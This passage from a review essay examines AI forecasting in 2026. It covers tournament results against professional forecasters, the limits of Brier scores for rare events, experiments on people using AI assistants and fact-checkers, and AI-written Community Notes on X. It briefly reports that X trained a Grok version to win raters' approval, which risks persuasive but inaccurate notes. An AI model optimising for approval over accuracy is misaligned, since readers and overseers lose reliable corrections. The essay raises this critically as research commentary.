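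In July, Good Judgment cited the earlier contests as evidence that humans still led by a wide margin. The 2026 results remove most of that support. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' remaining lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

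The best individual humans still outperform the best bots. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer contest, down from nine in the spring. Only the best systems have reached parity, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to both humans and bots, are similar. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the rankings.

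Even if machines were only as accurate as the best human forecasters, their speed and lower cost would let more people use forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took an AI system five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

Researchers disagree about whether machines will become much better at forecasting than people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do and humans are already near that limit. Current results fit this view, but they also fit the possibility that machines are improving steadily and happen to be passing the human level now.

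### Where the progress came from

Most of the improvement seems to have come from stronger general models. In Metaculus's first four contests, the choice of model made the biggest difference, and simple bots built on the latest models placed in the top five. These bots searched the news, used one standard prompt and combined several forecasts. xAI's equally simple entry gave a preview of Grok 4.20 the question and some search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. In January it tied with Cassi's much more elaborate system.

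Forecasting systems add a smaller gain. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, the five best systems beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good system is worth about nine months of model progress. By November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put the lead of specialised systems at about six months. Both figures are small compared with the progress since Autocast.

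In Autocast's x-risk sheet, a questionnaire about effects on existential risk, Zou and colleagues ticked the box for research that advances general prediction and similar abilities. They advised safety researchers to stop working on forecasting if it proved hard to avoid making AI more capable in general, even when only engineering better forecasting systems.

The evidence shows that general ability improves forecasting, but it doesn't show that forecasting research improves general ability, which is the condition in the warning. A system like Cassi's carries little of this risk because it leaves the underlying models unchanged. Training a model to forecast is riskier. The company Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to forecast as well as Gemini 3 Pro. Forecasting scores alone can't show whether such training also improves a model's reasoning on other tasks.

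Safety researchers have a different reason to hesitate before working on ordinary forecasting questions. If each new general model forecasts better anyway, their work brings the benefit forward by less than a year. They might achieve more by working on the kinds of questions that tournaments leave out.

### Rare disasters and unasked questions

The x-risk sheet also warns that forecasting tournaments are useful mainly for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. It quotes Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised superforecasting, as writing that nobody knows how to design a tournament for events with probabilities below 1%.

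Large relative errors in small probabilities barely change a Brier score. Suppose that each of many possible disasters has a 1% chance of happening this year. One forecaster says 1% for each, and another says 0.1%. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, about 1/200 of the gap between AI and superforecasters in January 2026. On average, only one in a hundred such disasters would happen. A tournament would therefore need a huge number of questions to tell the two forecasters apart, even though the difference could be vital to a government.

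Methods that win tournaments may even make this worse. Of the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, 38% had a minimum and maximum probability, which protects them from a disastrous score after a confident mistake. But a bot with a 2% minimum, for example, gives a 1-in-50 risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk the same probability. Metaculus also instructs models in its standard prompt to put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible when about two-thirds of yes-or-no questions resolve to no, but a leader in a nuclear crisis needs help anticipating the rare cases when the status quo doesn't hold.

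Leaders also need to know what will happen if they act. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead leaders about cause and effect. For instance, a recession may be more likely if the opposition wins an election because a weak economy helped the opposition win.

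Matching superforecasters is also a low standard in areas where they forecast badly, such as AI. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and cites a long list of examples compiled by Benjamin Todd. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on this subject in the past.

AI forecasters share the problem. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. These misses partly reflect a single mistake about the pace of AI, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors. But this is the subject Hendrycks and Mazeika most wanted leaders to judge well.

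Finally, a tournament tests forecasters only on questions that somebody has thought to ask. Zou and colleagues considered this the more important limit. They argued that when people implicitly give a neglected danger a probability of one in ten million and the real figure is closer to one in ten, pointing it out is worth orders of magnitude more than refining a known probability by a few percentage points. There is much less evidence that AI can do this well. Good Judgment found in its own trials that when leading models wrote forecasting questions on complex topics, they assumed data that didn't exist, left the criteria for an answer ambiguous and missed the political context that would make a question useful.

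## Do people judge better when AI helps them?

By summer 2026 the best forecasting bots and a team of professional forecasters were statistically tied, as Wilson reported. There is much less evidence on whether people judge better with AI's help. To test this, researchers have to compare people who use AI with both people who don't and the AI alone, because someone can improve on their own guess with AI's help and still do worse than if they had copied the AI's forecast.

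### Forecasting with an assistant

In the best-known experiment, run in November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Everyone had a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, which had been told to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model, but told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

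The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately biased one reduced it by 28%, but the difference was not significant. This is odd, because the biased assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When asked directly for the number of migrants, it gave a figure 471% too high, while the good assistant's figure was 20% too high.

This is partly due to a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. The answer was a very large number, and some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. People using the biased assistant gave much higher figures, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the data, so the new ranking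 needs to be replicated.

It is still unclear why bad advice helped people. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that participants could enter any number and often had little idea of the right order of magnitude, which even the biased model usually got right. If so, the benefit would be much smaller for experts, or for yes-or-no questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show that the assistants beat unaided judgement.

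A small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), did include such a group. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, but each person gave their own probabilities. Ming sorted the 42 people who had AI by how they used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always says 50% scores 25.

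| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than the people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it. Their poor result is uncomfortable because letting a person decide and a machine check is a common idea of responsible use.

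But two of the groups had only nine people, and Ming did not assign anyone to a way of using AI. The nine who reasoned well with it also scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. These traits predicted accuracy among people without AI too, so the nine might have forecast well anyway. Ming is preparing a larger trial that will, where possible, assign people to different ways of using AI.

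### When everyone asks the same model

An AI assistant can make people's individual judgments more accurate while making their combined judgment less accurate. The median of many forecasts is usually good because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If they all consult the same model, they may make the same mistake, and taking the median won't remove it.

This seems to have happened with the biased assistant when Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question. On average, its individual users were more accurate than those in the control group, but the error of their median forecast was nearly twice the control group's (0.28 against 0.15 on the study's scale). With the good assistant, the median forecast's error fell to 0.11. Including the Bitcoin question reverses the result for the biased assistant, so the experiment is inconclusive on this point.

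Consulting several chatbots may not help much, because they tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are older models, and the errors of newer ones that search the news separately may differ more.

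Spiro also found no sign that the models' shared errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test compared forecasts from just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the first ones after February 2023, when few people could have come to rely on ChatGPT. The test also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

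### Fact-checks that people simply read

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The AI correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human-written fact-checks did.

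*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, found that the AI confirmed only about 15% of the true headlines. It was unsure about 65% and labelled the other 20% false. Participants believed true headlines less when the AI called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. The AI's 90% detection rate for false headlines does not alone show that it could tell true from false, because a tool that called every headline false would have detected 100%.

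If "unsure" counts as an error, the AI was right about 52% of the headlines, hardly better than chance. A current model with web search would presumably do much better, so the experiment is poor evidence about today's AI fact-checkers. The finding that people gave up true beliefs because of what the AI said is more likely to apply to current models.

*Beyond AI advice* proposes avoiding this problem by having the person and the AI judge independently and then combining their answers. The combined answer can be more accurate because the person's answer no longer depends on the AI's. But the person ends up no better informed, so this method suits a newsroom or a moderation team better than a voter.

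In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with an AI. The conversations corrected their beliefs about those items but did not lastingly improve their ability to judge news. One participant began 60% confident that a genuine story about voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake. After the AI mentioned that outlets such as the *New York Times* had reported the vote, the participant became 100% confident that the story was real.

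The participant reached the right answer, but with more confidence than a chatbot's summary of the coverage can justify. An AI that invented the coverage might have been just as convincing, since in the experiments on conspiracy theories the same kind of dialogue could also promote false beliefs.

### Fact-checks that people vote on

On X, human raters have to find an AI fact-check helpful before most readers see it. The fact-checks are Community Notes, which are short, sourced corrections to posts. Volunteers write them and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and a note appears publicly under the post only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, while only humans rate them. X admitted the first AI writer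 that September.

The largest AI writer belongs to X's own team, which describes it in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It works as follows:

1. A model looks through posts that users have asked for a note on, or have questioned in some other way, and picks those most likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of X's chatbot Grok search the web and X, then draft notes or decide that the post doesn't need one.
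3. Other models reject drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat recent mistakes or cite sources that don't match the post's images.
4. Human contributors rate the notes that remain.
5. Another model watches the ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, to save the volunteers' time.

Few posts get through all of this. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The system drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Its notes became public on 946.

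Over the same period, this one system produced 52% of all public notes while using 22% of the ratings. The number of public notes per day, from humans and AI together, grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had no human-written note at all. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. So AI is probably covering some posts that volunteers would have missed, although volunteers would have written notes on others if the AI had not done so first.

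Outside researchers disagree about how often AI-written Community Notes become public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes became public between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and found that 13% of its notes became public, compared with 18% of human notes.

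The two comparisons cover different notes. R Street Institute counted every note on the platform, including human notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone rated. Li and Bakker looked only at posts their AI had written about. Humans had usually written their notes on these posts first, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. The human notes therefore collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for the AI notes), and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

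In the individual ratings, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all scored the AI's notes higher than human notes on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and much smaller on the right. It was largest for health claims and conspiracy theories, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content. The AI's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it, often because it took a joke or an opinion literally. Raters called the note unnecessary in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% of critical ratings of human notes.

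All these figures measure whether people approve of a note, not whether readers end up with truer beliefs. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that research examined notes written before AI writers joined.

X also trained one version of Grok to win raters' approval. The method resembles the reward modelling that made chatbots more persuasive in the political experiments and, in open models, slightly less accurate. Raters who usually disagree are harder to please than one listener, which should limit the problem but can't remove it, because people on both sides may share a mistake. AI notes therefore need regular accuracy checks that are separate from raters' approval.

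Another worry is that a few AI contributors now write many of the public notes on X. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight of them wrote 50.3% of public notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. An earlier count in the Columbia Journalism Review attributed 5% to 10% of public notes a day to eight AI accounts. One flaw in a popular system can now affect a large share of the corrections on X. These systems also rely on journalism that others have to pay for, since R Street Institute found that they mostly cite news agencies, broadcasters and professional fact-checkers.

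### Catching an AI's mistakes

People may also need protection from an AI that is trying to persuade them or is wrong. A plain warning might not be enough. In *Just the Facts*, dialogues with an AI changed people's minds about conspiracy theories even when the AI disclosed its aim. That AI was arguing for the truth, but disclosure seems unlikely to work better against a false argument.

A second AI that helps people check the first one's claims would be a stronger protection. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, some alone and some with an AI assistant. People working alone judged 62.5% of cases correctly. Those with help scored 61.7% or 64.5%, depending on the assistant.

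The totals were similar because people with an assistant did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. They caught only 20.6% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 36.7% for people working alone.

Whether AI help improves people's accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that help raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is right and, as in this study, lowers it by 16 points when the AI is wrong. People then gain overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. A very accurate AI easily exceeds that threshold, but people still do worse in the cases where it is wrong, which are the ones a human check is supposed to catch.

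*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people moved towards the machine's answer. After interacting with a language model, participants raised the probability they gave to the correct answer from 52% to 75%, and their accuracy rose from 56% to 69%. But the probability they gave to the model's guess rose more, from 53% to 81%. The probability they gave to the correct answer did not rise significantly more when they saw the model's arguments, which suggests that people were mostly following the guess and not weighing the reasons for it.

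It would help if models indicated when their answers were uncertain. But they would have to make clear what the uncertainty means, because participants in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment were more inclined to believe false headlines when the model was "unsure" about them.

### From a good forecast to a good decision

Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly wanted to help political leaders in a crisis. The people in these experiments were mostly online participants, students and social media volunteers, with time to think and little at stake. Leaders have more help from experts, but also less time and stronger reasons to prefer one answer.

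In the x-risk sheet for Autocast, Zou and colleagues listed several ways in which even a good forecast could lead to a bad decision. For example, leaders may put off acting because they can always wait for a better forecast, although many dangers are easiest to prevent early.

Another mistake is reading a 3% probability as "it won't happen". A government that ignores ten independent dangers, each with a 3% chance of happening this year, has about a 26% chance of suffering at least one of them.

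Zou and colleagues also warned that a forecasting system may increase its users' confidence more than their knowledge. The trials above are relevant mainly to this warning, and the participants who moved further towards the model's guess than towards the truth are a mild example of it. None of the trials measured delay or the neglect of small probabilities.

Zou and colleagues left the sheet's box on human reliability unticked because they expected finished systems to eventually forecast without people. That reasoning is correct about producing a forecast, but all of these warnings concern the person who receives it. In Ming's pilot, both the best and the worst human results came from people using the same four models.

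Zou and colleagues also wanted tools that bring up dangers people have wrongly dismissed as misinformation. Such a tool needs different standards from a fact-checker, because a false alarm takes up some of an adviser's time, while wrongly dismissing a real danger could be disastrous. A tool that rejected true claims as often as ChatGPT 3.5 did would be harmful here.

The closest thing to such a tool in these trials is a "Socratic" chatbot that Ming gave to a separate group of 30 people. It withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Nine of the 30 reasoned back and forth with it productively, compared with nine of the 42 who had ordinary chatbots, a difference that could easily be chance. People who would otherwise have copied the AI's answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10.

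A busy minister probably won't keep using such an unpleasant tool, so advisers might have to use it and pass on what they find. A crisis exercise could test this arrangement by giving the tool to half the teams and planting some errors in its output, much as Schoenegger and colleagues did with their biased assistant. The organisers could then count how many overlooked dangers each team noticed and how many planted errors it accepted.
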